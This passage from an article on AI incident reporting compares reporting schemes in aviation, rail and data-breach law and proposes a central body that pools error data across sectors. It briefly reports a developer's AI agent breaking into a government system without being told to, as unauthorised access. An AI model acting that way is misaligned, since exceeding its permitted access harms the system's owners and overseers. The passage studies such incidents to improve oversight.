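| How far the risk developed | Hazard, exposed hazard, near miss or harm | Unauthorised access, with no known harm to patients |
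| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Apparently voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open |
| Action afterwards | Sharing or publishing information, audit, regulatory action | Government review |

The type of incident may help explain the slow response. Wei and Heim use "security" to mean protecting AI from outsiders and "safety" to mean protecting outsiders from AI. The breach was therefore a safety incident, but OpenAI described it as a "security vulnerability" in the website and sent it to an inbox for such reports. Staff checked whether the weakness was real, as they would with any tip-off. It was more unusual that a developer's agent had broken into a government system without anyone telling it to.

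One practical lesson from the nine industries is to collect reports from several sources. In a European poll, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. People harmed by a chatbot will probably also complain to the company first, if they complain at all, but Wei and Heim found that some developers had no channel for reporting harm.

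Near misses are also worth collecting. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. A reporting scheme limited to serious harm would exclude most such incidents. But near misses are harder to define in AI than in aviation, and a scheme that included them could fill up with ordinary product complaints.

Thresholds also have to be precise, because companies exploit gaps. Some US states used to exempt encrypted data from their data breach reporting rules, so companies didn't report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. When states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The term "serious incident" leaves a developer's lawyers at least as much room for interpretation.

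The hardest choice is between learning from mistakes and punishing them. US pilots and other aviation staff can report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the space agency NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes names, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received over two million reports since 1975. The railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, because they compete intensely and guard their technical data. The AI industry also has hardly any trade unions, which help run some other voluntary aviation schemes.

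### What a central body could do

A central body could find faults too small for any single user of the model to notice. Suppose an update doubles a model's share of wrong answers from 1% to 2%, and ten organisations in different fields each check 300 answers. Each would normally find about three errors and now finds about six. One organisation can't conclude much from that, because chance alone would produce six or more errors about 8% of the time. Their pooled results contain about 60 errors in 3,000 answers where 30 would be normal, which chance would almost never produce.

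If a developer reported a fault to a central office, the office could also warn the regulators of hospitals, banks and schools the same day, so the developer wouldn't have to guess whom to contact. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already does something similar for accidents. It takes reports from the public and passes oil spills to the environmental regulator and train accidents to the railway regulator.

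Two other jobs don't belong to any one sector: handling incidents during a model's development, before any sector uses it, and overseeing uses that no regulator supervises, such as companionship. For both, the central body would need power over developers, including the right to see their logs and demand a correction. A medical regulator can stop a hospital from using a model, but that doesn't protect a bank or a teenager using the same model.

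The body would depend on sector regulators for most of its evidence about harm. To pool the ten organisations' results, it would need each one to record the model version, the number of answers it checked and the errors it found. It would also need people who can recognise an error, such as a doctor to judge whether a summary left out something important and a credit officer to judge whether a loan file is wrong. Because normal error rates differ between organisations, it would be fairer to compare each organisation's own results before and after the update.

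It is doubtful that one body should both collect reports and punish companies. Australia's planned regulator would have the power to do both, which suits serious incidents that companies must report. For near misses, the aviation evidence suggests a separate confidential channel run by a body that can't impose fines, such as Australia's AI Safety Institute. Developers might still decline to take part, as most of the railways did.

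Some regulators would also find it hard to share their findings. US bank examiners' findings are confidential, so a central body might get only totals from them, such as how many errors banks found with each version of a model. Totals would be enough to spot a faulty update, but the central body would then have to ask the developer for the individual cases.
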